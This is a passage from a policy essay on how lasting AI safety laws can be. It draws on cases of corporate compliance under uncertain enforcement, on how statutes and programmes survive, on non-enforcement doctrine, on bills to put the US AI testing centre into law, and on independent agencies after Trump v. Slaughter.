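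Bisetti, Lewellen and colleagues (2022) studied close elections to the House of Representatives and found that plants polluted more and spent less on controls after a narrow Republican win. In slides presenting the work, Bisetti attributes this mainly to changes in how much enforcement firms expect. That explanation is an inference, but it fits what happens when inspectors stop work. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, soot from power plants rose nearly 20 per cent above average, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*. After the EPA announced in 2020 that it would relax enforcement during the pandemic, particulate pollution rose by 14 per cent in counties with six or more facilities that had to report toxic emissions, according to a study described by Grist.

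Wang, by contrast, found that firms reduce toxic releases when climate policy becomes more uncertain, likely because uncertainty can also mean that stricter rules may be coming. A company that expects stricter rules has reason to prepare early, so its response depends on which way it thinks policy will move.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to give up control of TikTok's American business. Otherwise, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the app. The penalty was $5,000 per user, and *Lessons Learned From the TikTok Saga* (Rozenshtein, 2025) calculates a maximum of $850 billion for 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and it took effect on January 19, 2025.

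Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores, and the infrastructure companies Oracle and Akamai stopped providing services to it. Trump, who would take office the next day, publicly urged companies to restore service and promised to protect them. Oracle and Akamai restored service within hours. On January 20 Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days, and later extended the suspension repeatedly.

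Apple and Google waited for a firmer promise before returning TikTok to their app stores. Both wrote to the Justice Department, and Bondi (2025), then attorney general, replied to Apple that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against it for the period. Both companies restored the app on February 13, according to OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025).

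These promises had doubtful legal value. *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) explained that courts rarely hold the government to a promise not to enforce a law, because a president could then suspend any statute by promising not to enforce it. The government has five years to sue, so a president who took office in January 2029 would have about a year to act on the earliest violations. The law allowed one 90-day extension if the president certified to Congress that a binding sale was under way, but Trump did not use it.

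Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum penalty is an expected loss of $850 million. The companies must have thought the chance much smaller, or had other reasons to accept the risk. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* suggests that they relied on Trump's promise, gambled that a later government would have higher priorities than fighting over a popular app, and perhaps feared retaliation if they refused his offer. This explanation comes from outside commentators, not the companies. Google declined to give a shareholder its board's papers on the subject without a court order.

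Oracle and Akamai resumed service to TikTok weeks before Apple and Google did, even though a hosting company risked a penalty for every user and an app store risked one only when somebody downloaded or updated the app. Legal exposure alone therefore cannot explain who moved first. Oracle later became one of three investors that together hold 45 per cent of TikTok's American business, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), so it may have had more to gain from the administration's goodwill. Companies still took the risk into account. Documents described in Jacobin's *Big Tech Quietly Demanded Immunity for Working With TikTok* (2026) show that Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft pressed for additional assurances and received them.

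The law achieved at least a formal separation when the sale closed in January 2026. But for a year, some companies with excellent legal advice had relied on a president's assurance over a statute that Congress had not changed. Google and Microsoft also develop advanced AI models, and a future president could give them the same kind of assurance about an AI safety law.

### How AI developers have responded

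Evidence about AI developers is thinner. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security and had criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said publicly that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

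Meta openly refused to sign, but it did not refuse to obey the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that doesn't sign still has to prove compliance by other means. Signing also doesn't show that a company expects the Act to last, because the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, which would be useful even to a company lobbying for repeal.

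The EU's duties on high-risk uses of AI would make a better test, because companies had to prepare for August 2026 while legislators debated a deferral. The deferral gave companies that had held back another 16 months, while those that finished early had paid for work they did not yet need. It is unclear how many held back. Even widespread delay would not prove that companies were waiting because they expected a reversal, since the technical standards were unfinished and they could not be sure what compliance would require.

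In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their voluntary testing agreements after Trump took office, although they could have stopped, and three more companies signed up. Their reasons are unclear, but they may have wanted expert testing, official goodwill or a way to head off compulsory rules.

Nobody has shown that an AI developer broke a binding safety rule because it expected the rule to disappear. Even if the Midas Project's disputed allegations against OpenAI under SB 53 proved correct, the cause could be haste or a different reading of the text. The idea that AI developers would behave this way is so far an inference from other industries, and it is more plausible for some duties than for others. A smokestack scrubber is a large investment that loses much of its value if the rule is repealed, while publishing a safety framework costs a big developer very little. Developers would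 be more tempted to wait if a law required them to protect model weights against foreign intelligence services or hold back a profitable release. SB 53's penalties are too small to deter a company from avoiding costs on that scale, even one certain the law would last.

### Companies that keep complying

A company that has already paid to comply saves only the running costs if it stops. It may also have reorganised itself around the rule. *In-House Regulators* challenges the assumption that firms go back to how they were organised before once they are deregulated. The essay draws on finance, privacy and medicine, where regulators set broad standards and leave firms to work out how to meet them. An AI developer that has built a testing team could similarly keep it after a repeal, particularly if the team also finds faults that matter to customers.

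Other governments can give companies another reason to keep to stricter standards when they expect a rule to be weakened. In July 2019, as Trump prepared to weaken federal limits on car emissions, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing emissions through the 2026 model year. The terms were stricter than Trump's plan but looser than Obama's rule, according to the World Economic Forum's *Four major car companies have joined California in tightening emissions* (2019). California accounted for about 12 per cent of US vehicle sales, and the carmakers hoped for one set of requirements across the country. Mary Nichols, the state's chief air regulator, said they also wanted to avoid the cost and bad publicity of a fight over the rollback.

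A month later, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it closed without action. In March 2020 the administration cut the required annual improvement in fuel efficiency from 5 per cent to 1.5 per cent, Autoblog (2020) reported. The four companies still turned their voluntary promises into binding agreements that August, and Volvo joined them. A Ford spokesperson told CalMatters (2020) that the company would pursue the policies best for the environment, its customers and its business "regardless of what political party is in power". Compliance was probably cheaper for these companies than for their rivals, since the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* describes the terms as consistent with the companies' existing plans to electrify their cars.

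General Motors, Fiat Chrysler and Toyota sided with Trump in the court case over California's powers. General Motors withdrew within three weeks of the November 2020 election, which Biden won, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed in February 2021.

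## Would putting AI safety rules into statute make them last?

Carmakers could gamble on a rollback because federal emission limits are regulations, which a president's appointees can rewrite. A company that hoped to outlast a frontier AI statute would need Congress to repeal it or an administration to leave it unused. Repeal is difficult, but leaving a law unused is much easier, and most of the 2026 AI proposals would do little to prevent it.

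### What a repeal has to get through

A repeal bill has to pass every stage that a new law does. It begins in committee, where the chair can decline to schedule a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and a bill to repeal an AI law would join the same queue. Both chambers must then pass identical text. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, prolonging debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The president can veto the bill, and Congress has overridden fewer than one in twenty vetoes in its history.

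Budget bills avoid the filibuster, so a bare majority could probably use one to remove the testing centre's money or cut a fine to zero. It could not repeal a duty to publish a safety framework this way, because that duty is not mainly about money. The filibuster is also only a Senate rule, and a later majority could end it for laws, as simple majorities did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017.

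### Can Congress forbid repeal?

Congress could try to add its own obstacle to repeal, such as requiring a two-thirds vote. That requirement would have no force, because American courts inherited from England the doctrine that one legislature cannot bind the next. The Supreme Court restated the doctrine in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), but held that the government may owe damages if a new law breaks a contract the government has signed.

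Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the doctrine in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), arguing that the Constitution's text and structure do not support it and that legislatures already bind their successors in practice, for instance by borrowing money. In their view, courts should judge a law that protects itself from repeal by the same standards as any other law. The law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied that this would let a temporary majority lock in its preferences. American courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view.

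The Affordable Care Act of 2010 contained a clause of this sort. The Act created a board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, and allowed Congress to abolish it only through a resolution introduced by February 1, 2017 and passed by three-fifths of each chamber. Neither Obama nor Trump appointed any members. Congress abolished the board in a budget law in February 2018, a year after the deadline.

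Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that politicians can protect a policy without formal rules that make it harder to change. They can do it just as well by strengthening the policy's allies, weakening its opponents or changing who takes part in politics. Courts object to formal entrenchment but mostly ignore these other methods. On this account, a statute's legal form is only part of why it lasts. An AI law with no organised supporters would be protected only by the difficulty of repealing it, and an administration could still neglect it.

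### How long laws and programmes survive

Herbert Kaufman found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that 148 of 175 federal bodies operating in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62 per cent of the agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997, and that political turnover was a major cause. The results differ partly because Kaufman started with bodies that had already lasted until 1923 and missed those created and closed between 1923 and 1973, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation. The US testing centre is three years old, so Lewis's figure is the better guide to its prospects.

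In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They distinguished programmes that ended from those that were only reorganised, so a change of name like the testing centre's would not count as an ending. Changes in the parties' strength in Congress after a programme began strongly affected both its survival and its size. A law that one party passes on a narrow vote may therefore be vulnerable, because losing a few seats could leave its supporters in the minority. However, the study covers programmes, so its findings apply better to a testing centre than to duties on developers.

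In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan examined how soon Congress amended major post-war laws, and found that the timing depended on political conditions when a law passed as well as on later ones. A narrow vote may therefore continue to affect a law after it passes. Opponents too weak to repeal it may still have enough votes to attach changes to a bill that Congress has to pass. Amendment isn't always a defeat, though, since a frontier AI law that Congress never amended would probably suffer from policy drift.

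### Emptying a law without repealing it

An administration can weaken a law without a vote in Congress. Most statutes only authorise spending. Congress must provide the money separately, usually every year, and a president may still withhold it. In August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion while the case continued. An administration can also leave posts empty, as two presidents did with the Medicare board.

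Many laws have little effect until an agency writes detailed rules. In 2010 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 270 days to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. A court struck down the Commission's first rule in 2013. The charity Oxfam sued over the delay that followed, and a judge ordered the Commission to speed up. It issued a second rule in June 2016, which Congress cancelled under the Congressional Review Act eight months later. But Congress left in place the Commission's duty to write a rule, and the Commission issued a third, weaker one in December 2020. The statute eventually produced disclosure, more than a decade late.

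Waivers can suspend a law's main requirements. The No Child Left Behind Act required every pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014. When Congress failed to update that unrealistic target, Obama's officials excused more than 40 states from it. Officials with the same power over an AI law could use it to set aside an outdated rule or a sound one.

Finally, officials can simply not enforce a law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

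### Why courts rarely order enforcement

The leading case on non-enforcement is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its resources, priorities and chances of winning, and that it does not coerce anyone by declining to act. Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when an agency must enforce the law. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it abandoned its legal duties.

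A challenger must also show a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. People who fear a future AI catastrophe would struggle even more to prove an injury.

Missed deadlines are easier to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency unlawfully withholds, but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limited this to specific steps that the law requires. A judge could order an official to issue a rule on AI audits if a statute required one, but could not enforce a general duty to manage AI risk well.

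Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so successive administrations could adopt opposite ones. For example, the Federal Communications Commission imposed net neutrality rules on internet providers in 2015, dropped them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this deference and required judges to find the best reading themselves. A federal appeals court relied on that decision in January 2025 to strike down the restored rules.

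*Loper Bright* would make it harder for a hostile administration to shrink an AI law by reinterpreting it, and for a sympathetic one to apply an old definition to a new kind of system. Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does this by tying any increase in its thresholds to the level the under secretary "determines is best calculated" to cover developers who pose catastrophic risk. Judges would probably respect a reasonable choice under that wording, whichever administration made it.

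### The bills to give the testing centre a legal basis

In February 2026, senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would write the US testing centre into law. The draft Great American AI Act borrowed from it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In June, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The table tests the main clauses of the House bill as they stood in mid-June, before committee amendments.

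| What the bill provides | What a hostile administration could still do |
|---|---|
| The Commerce Department must establish the centre within 60 days | Keep it very small |
| The department must appoint a qualified director within three months | Appoint someone opposed to the work, or dismiss a director who resists |
| The centre must evaluate "covered frontier systems" from the United States and hostile countries | Test very few, or define the term so narrowly that few American models qualify |
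| Developers may sign voluntary testing agreements | Discourage them from signing |
| The director may publish evaluations | Publish none |
| The White House must include the director in any formal process on AI policy | Make decisions informally |
| The department must report to Congress every year, including on new capabilities that affect security | Report late or vaguely |
| Congress may provide $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Request less |
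| The centre's legal basis ends after five years | Wait |

The bill would stop an administration from lawfully abolishing the centre without Congress, as it could now. But it would have prevented little of the damage in 2026. The White House could still have removed Collin Burns after four days, and officials could still have stopped the centre from publishing its findings. The three-month deadline applies only to the first director, so a later vacancy could last indefinitely. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do roughly what it already does, "but maybe a little bit better".

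The committee's amendments would do more to protect the centre's mission. They add research on interpreting how models work, standards for AI agents, and assessment of trends in autonomous AI research and development. A commerce secretary could not delete these tasks by rewriting a mission statement, but could neglect them. Jay Obernolte withdrew amendments to raise the budget to $100 million and remove the 15-person limit on specially paid experts, and Roll Call reported that the right figures were still uncertain.

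The earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would give the centre much more to do, including licensing outside auditors, referring violations to the attorney general and publishing regular summaries of audit findings. MeriTalk had reported that Obernolte wanted to make the centre's work permanent, but the draft would end the centre's legal basis after three years.

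### Writing a law for an unwilling administration

A duty is harder for officials to neglect if it applies directly to companies. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and pass an audit by an auditor who would not need a government licence. These duties would take effect within a year of the law's passage, even if officials had written no rules. The stricter checks on very large developers are more vulnerable to neglect because only licensed bodies could carry them out. If the under secretary licensed none, developers would have nobody to hire. An auditing firm waiting for a licence might be able to sue over the missed 180-day deadline, because it would be losing business.

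The most direct answer to *Heckler* is to let others enforce the law, since the ruling protects only an agency's own decision not to act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that state attorneys general who opt in could seek the FRONTIER Act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Great American AI Act draft includes a similar power, but if the federal government sues a developer, any state case over the same violations must stop until the federal case ends. A hostile Justice Department could therefore delay state cases by filing a weak case and pursuing it slowly.

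Congress could also let private citizens sue to enforce AI safety rules. The Clean Air Act already allows such suits against polluters and against officials who miss mandatory deadlines. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that plaintiffs must show concrete harm to themselves, not just a violation of a statute. Employees who suffer retaliation can easily meet that test. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Great American AI Act draft would entitle whistleblowers to reinstatement and double back pay. A broader right to sue would bring more enforcement, but also more weak claims and inconsistent rulings.

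State enforcement matters more if the federal law blocks state rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and its official summary mentions no end date for the ban.

Multi-year funding would protect the centre from an annual budget fight. The Great American AI Act draft goes further by letting the centre charge auditors and large developers fees and spend the money without a vote in Congress. But the director "may" collect these fees, and so could choose not to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, also gets its money without an annual vote, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request any for a quarter.

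Automatic updates would help keep a statute's computing threshold from becoming outdated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years (six halvings), developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The FRONTIER Act's threshold could only rise, so it would miss the newer model unless Congress changed the law. A formula could lower the threshold every year unless officials published reasons not to, though the law would then also cover more harmless models and small developers.

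Expiry dates make it easier for laws to end through neglect. In the Great American AI Act draft, developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the duty would lapse two years later. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 40 per cent chance of opposing a law. The chance that all three would want to repeal it is about 6 per cent (0.4³), but the chance that at least one would refuse to renew it is about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). In practice, elections tend to move all three in the same direction, which would narrow the gap. A law signed in mid-2027 would come up for renewal in the next presidential term whether it lasted three years or five.

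Congress could instead restrict AI development by default, so that the restrictions hold if an administration does nothing. The bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would ban the release of a covered model unless its developer took part in federal testing, with penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new agency is running and has set clear rules, so an administration that refused to set up the agency would prolong the pause. A prolonged pause would give developers a strong reason to seek repeal, and it could halt useful work because officials were slow. A hostile administration could also set up the agency quickly and approve almost everything.

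## Can an independent agency shield AI oversight from elections?

A statute can require officials to enforce AI safety rules, but those officials usually answer to the president. For more than a century, Congress's main remedy was the independent agency, whose leaders the president could not fire over policy disagreements. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license AI developers, and that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court removed the legal protection that most such agencies depended on.

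### The tools of independence

Fixed, staggered terms stop a new president from replacing an agency's whole leadership at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, so about three terms expire during each presidential term. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so only two expire. Early departures speed up turnover, and by custom the FTC chair resigns soon after the White House changes party.

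Removal protection limits the reasons a president can dismiss an agency's members. The FTC's statute lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Without such a limit, a president can dismiss members at any time before their fixed terms end.

The law limits how many seats one party can hold on a mixed-party board. At the FTC, the limit is three of five. The minority cannot outvote the majority, but it sees the same evidence and can publish its objections. An agency with its own funding does not have to ask Congress for money every year. Expert career staff carry knowledge from one administration to the next, and civil service law ordinarily protects them from dismissal for political reasons. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) explains that Congress chose this kind of design in 1914 because it wanted expertise and continuity beyond the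 electoral cycle.

Staggered terms and party limits slowed political change at independent agencies but did not prevent it, since presidents usually chose the chair and soon gained a majority. The Federal Communications Commission has both, yet it adopted and repealed net neutrality rules as its majority changed parties.

### The model case: central banks

Economists favour independent central banks because of time inconsistency, a government's temptation to abandon a good plan once people have acted on it. A government that has promised low inflation can create a brief boom by letting prices rise faster than people expected. People come to anticipate this, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no additional jobs.

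Kenneth Rogoff proposed a remedy in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985): appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simplified version of the model, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and u is a shock such as a jump in oil prices. Output differs from its normal level by y = π − πᵉ − u. The policymaker would like output to be k above normal, and chooses π to minimise

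π² + λ(y − k)²,

where λ is the weight on output. If people's expectations are right on average, inflation averages λk and output is y = −u/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1 and k = 4, inflation averages 4 per cent, and a shock of 3 lowers output by 1.5 per cent. A banker with λ = 0.25 cuts average inflation to 1 per cent without lowering average output, but the same shock lowers output by 2.4 per cent. Rogoff concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than the public does, but should still give some weight to output.

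Similarly, an AI regulator whose head cared more about safety than the government did would be less tempted to exempt models that failed a test. But it might also refuse a justified exemption, such as one for a model urgently needed to defend against a cyberattack.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

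Later research weakened the claim that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with strong financial industries opposed to inflation tended to have both independent central banks and low inflation. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) studied more than 100 countries and found no general relationship between independence and inflation, with a significant effect in only a minority of countries. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), however, found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in developing countries.

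*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, may explain some of the disagreement. Central bank reforms reduced inflation most in countries with moderate limits on politicians. Where limits were weak, politicians could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, policy was already less distorted. Legal independence for an AI regulator would therefore help most where a government is tempted to interfere but still obeys the courts. The comparison is imperfect because statisticians publish inflation every month, while nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe nearly as well, so a safety regulator would find it harder to prove that it was doing its job.

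### Do insulated agencies last longer?

David Lewis also used his data on agency closures in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design* (2004), and found that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis examined 425 agencies and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated than those created by statute. The US testing centre was created by executive action.

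The difference in survival may not come entirely from the agencies' design, because a coalition strong enough to write protections into law may also be strong enough to defend the agency later. Survival is also weak evidence that an agency's policies lasted, since new leaders can reverse its work without abolishing it. And the agencies Lewis studied operated while courts still upheld removal protection for commissions.

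### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican commissioners. He replaced Lina Khan as chair and she resigned, leaving two members from each party. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had ruled on the merits.

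On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must rely on other officials to help carry out the laws on his behalf. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials, Roberts argued, only if he can dismiss them at will. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress treated the removal of department heads as the president's power, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld the dismissal of a postmaster.

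The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Court unanimously upheld removal protection for the FTC. It reasoned that the agency exercised no executive power because its work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts countered that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties, all of which later decisions had classed as executive. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

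Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not settle who may limit removals, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision when they built the modern government. She accepted that accountability to the president matters, but said that stability and impartial administration do too. She also pointed out that other safeguards of independence, such as fixed terms and mixed-party boards, are much weaker without removal protection, because a president can cut terms short and remove the other party's members. The agencies she listed as exposed included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the closest American models for a technical safety regulator.

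Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that the agencies' large powers had moved to the president. A president would probably veto any bill to take them back, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to recover powers it had granted by a simple majority.

The ruling is likely to make policy more volatile. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts larger swings between administrations because presidents can now reshape an agency's leadership. In an early example involving AI, the FTC issued a policy statement within days of the decision suggesting that its 1914 statute might override some state AI laws, although it acknowledged that the statute does not expressly do so. Branch notes that the statement closely follows White House policy. But it is weak evidence of the ruling's effect, because all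 of the commission's members had been Republicans since March 2025.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The same day, the Court reached the opposite result in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), voting five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office during the litigation. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was dismissing Cook, whose term runs to 2038, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denied. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

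Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. He also held that "cause" is a substantial threshold, and that courts can ask whether the stated reason is a pretext for obtaining a "more congenial" replacement. Trump may try again to remove her if he follows the proper procedure. The Court upheld the removal protection itself because the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control.

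Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds the history superficial and suggests that the majority made a policy judgement about the danger of political control over interest rates. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

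An AI regulator would struggle to qualify for the same exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may look for a precedent from the founding era, and AI oversight has none. A regulator that wrote rules, licensed models and fined developers would also be doing the kind of work the Court classed as executive at the FTC. Its supporters could argue that AI safety, like low inflation, requires governments to resist short-term temptation, but the Court did not say this is enough to qualify. Congress could not safely give the job to the Federal Reserve either, because the Supreme Court declined, in a footnote, to extend the exception to new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

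### What Congress can still build

The legal case for independence is strongest for an agency that investigates and reports but does not regulate. The Supreme Court has said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, already works this way, and the president cannot dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. A similar office could test frontier models and publish the results. But it could not penalize developers that refuse to cooperate, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Elections could also still threaten the office through Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding after Republicans won control of both chambers.

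Career staff keep their legal protection for now. In 1886 the Court allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of officers whom department heads appoint, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the new ruling left their position unresolved. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks the ruling made legal challenges possible. An administration can also weaken the protection without winning a case. Justice Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands of positions into a category without the usual safeguards. Civil servants can appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but an appeals court held in December 2025 that the president may remove its members without cause. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to review a former member's case, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules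 Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

Funding outside the annual budget is also lawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by seven votes to two. Congress can still reduce the money, and in July 2025 it cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A director can also decline to request the money, as the bureau's acting director did in 2025.

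Voting rules could make a commission's policies harder to reverse. The Congressional Research Service mentions minimum attendance and supermajorities as options. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act, the president's three allies could not repeal a safety rule by themselves, even if the president fired the other two members. But without a fourth vote, the commission also could not update the rule or punish a violation, so the protection against reversal would increase the risk of policy drift.

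The government could also put expertise in federally funded research centres, which universities, companies and non-profit organisations run under renewable contracts that normally last up to five years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is one. The centres' scientists are not federal employees, so a president cannot fire them directly. A centre with classified facilities could test models for dangerous capabilities and keep the same team through an election. But it would depend on a single customer, the sponsoring agency, which could change the assignment, restrict publication or end the contract.

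Licensed private evaluators could serve several customers. Wilf-Townsend argues that giving them longer licences, which officials could revoke only through a formal process, would partly insulate testing from daily politics. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes private verification, wants accredited testers to work around the US testing centre, while the government keeps the power to punish or stop a developer (Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*).

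Private evaluators may depend on the companies they evaluate instead of the president. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid often falsely reported compliance. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent and pollution also fell. An AI law could copy those rules, but a government body would still have to run the fund and issue licences, and officials under the president could misuse both powers. Courts may also object if Congress lets private firms make binding decisions, though in 2025 the Supreme Court accepted an arrangement in which a private company advised and a federal agency decided.

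The *Slaughter* ruling does not bind the states, because it interprets the president's powers. California's Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits to driverless taxi services, has members with staggered six-year terms. The governor appoints them, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house. A state AI commission could use the same design, although federal preemption could take away its authority even if its members stayed in office.

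No single government would directly control an international body, but its largest funders could still influence it. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, before his term ended. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return. Governments can also leave, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. An AI testing body would also need states to let it examine models that they may regard as military assets.

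### Independence in Britain and the European Union

Parliament can still protect the head of a British regulator from being dismissed at will. Ministers can dismiss the chair of Ofcom, which enforces the law on harmful internet content, only on listed grounds such as misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has no such protection. Even a statutory regulator can come under pressure. In January 2025 ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

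In the European Union, EU law can protect a national agency's independence from its own government. Hungary ended its data protection supervisor's six-year term early, at the end of 2011, by creating a new authority. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then he had been out of office for more than two years. The AI Act also requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. However, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for frontier models, is not an independent agency. The Commission does not answer to any one national government, so an election in France or Germany cannot replace it. But it also proposes the EU's laws and negotiates its trade deals, so it could be tempted to give up strict enforcement in return for another political goal.

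### The accountability objection

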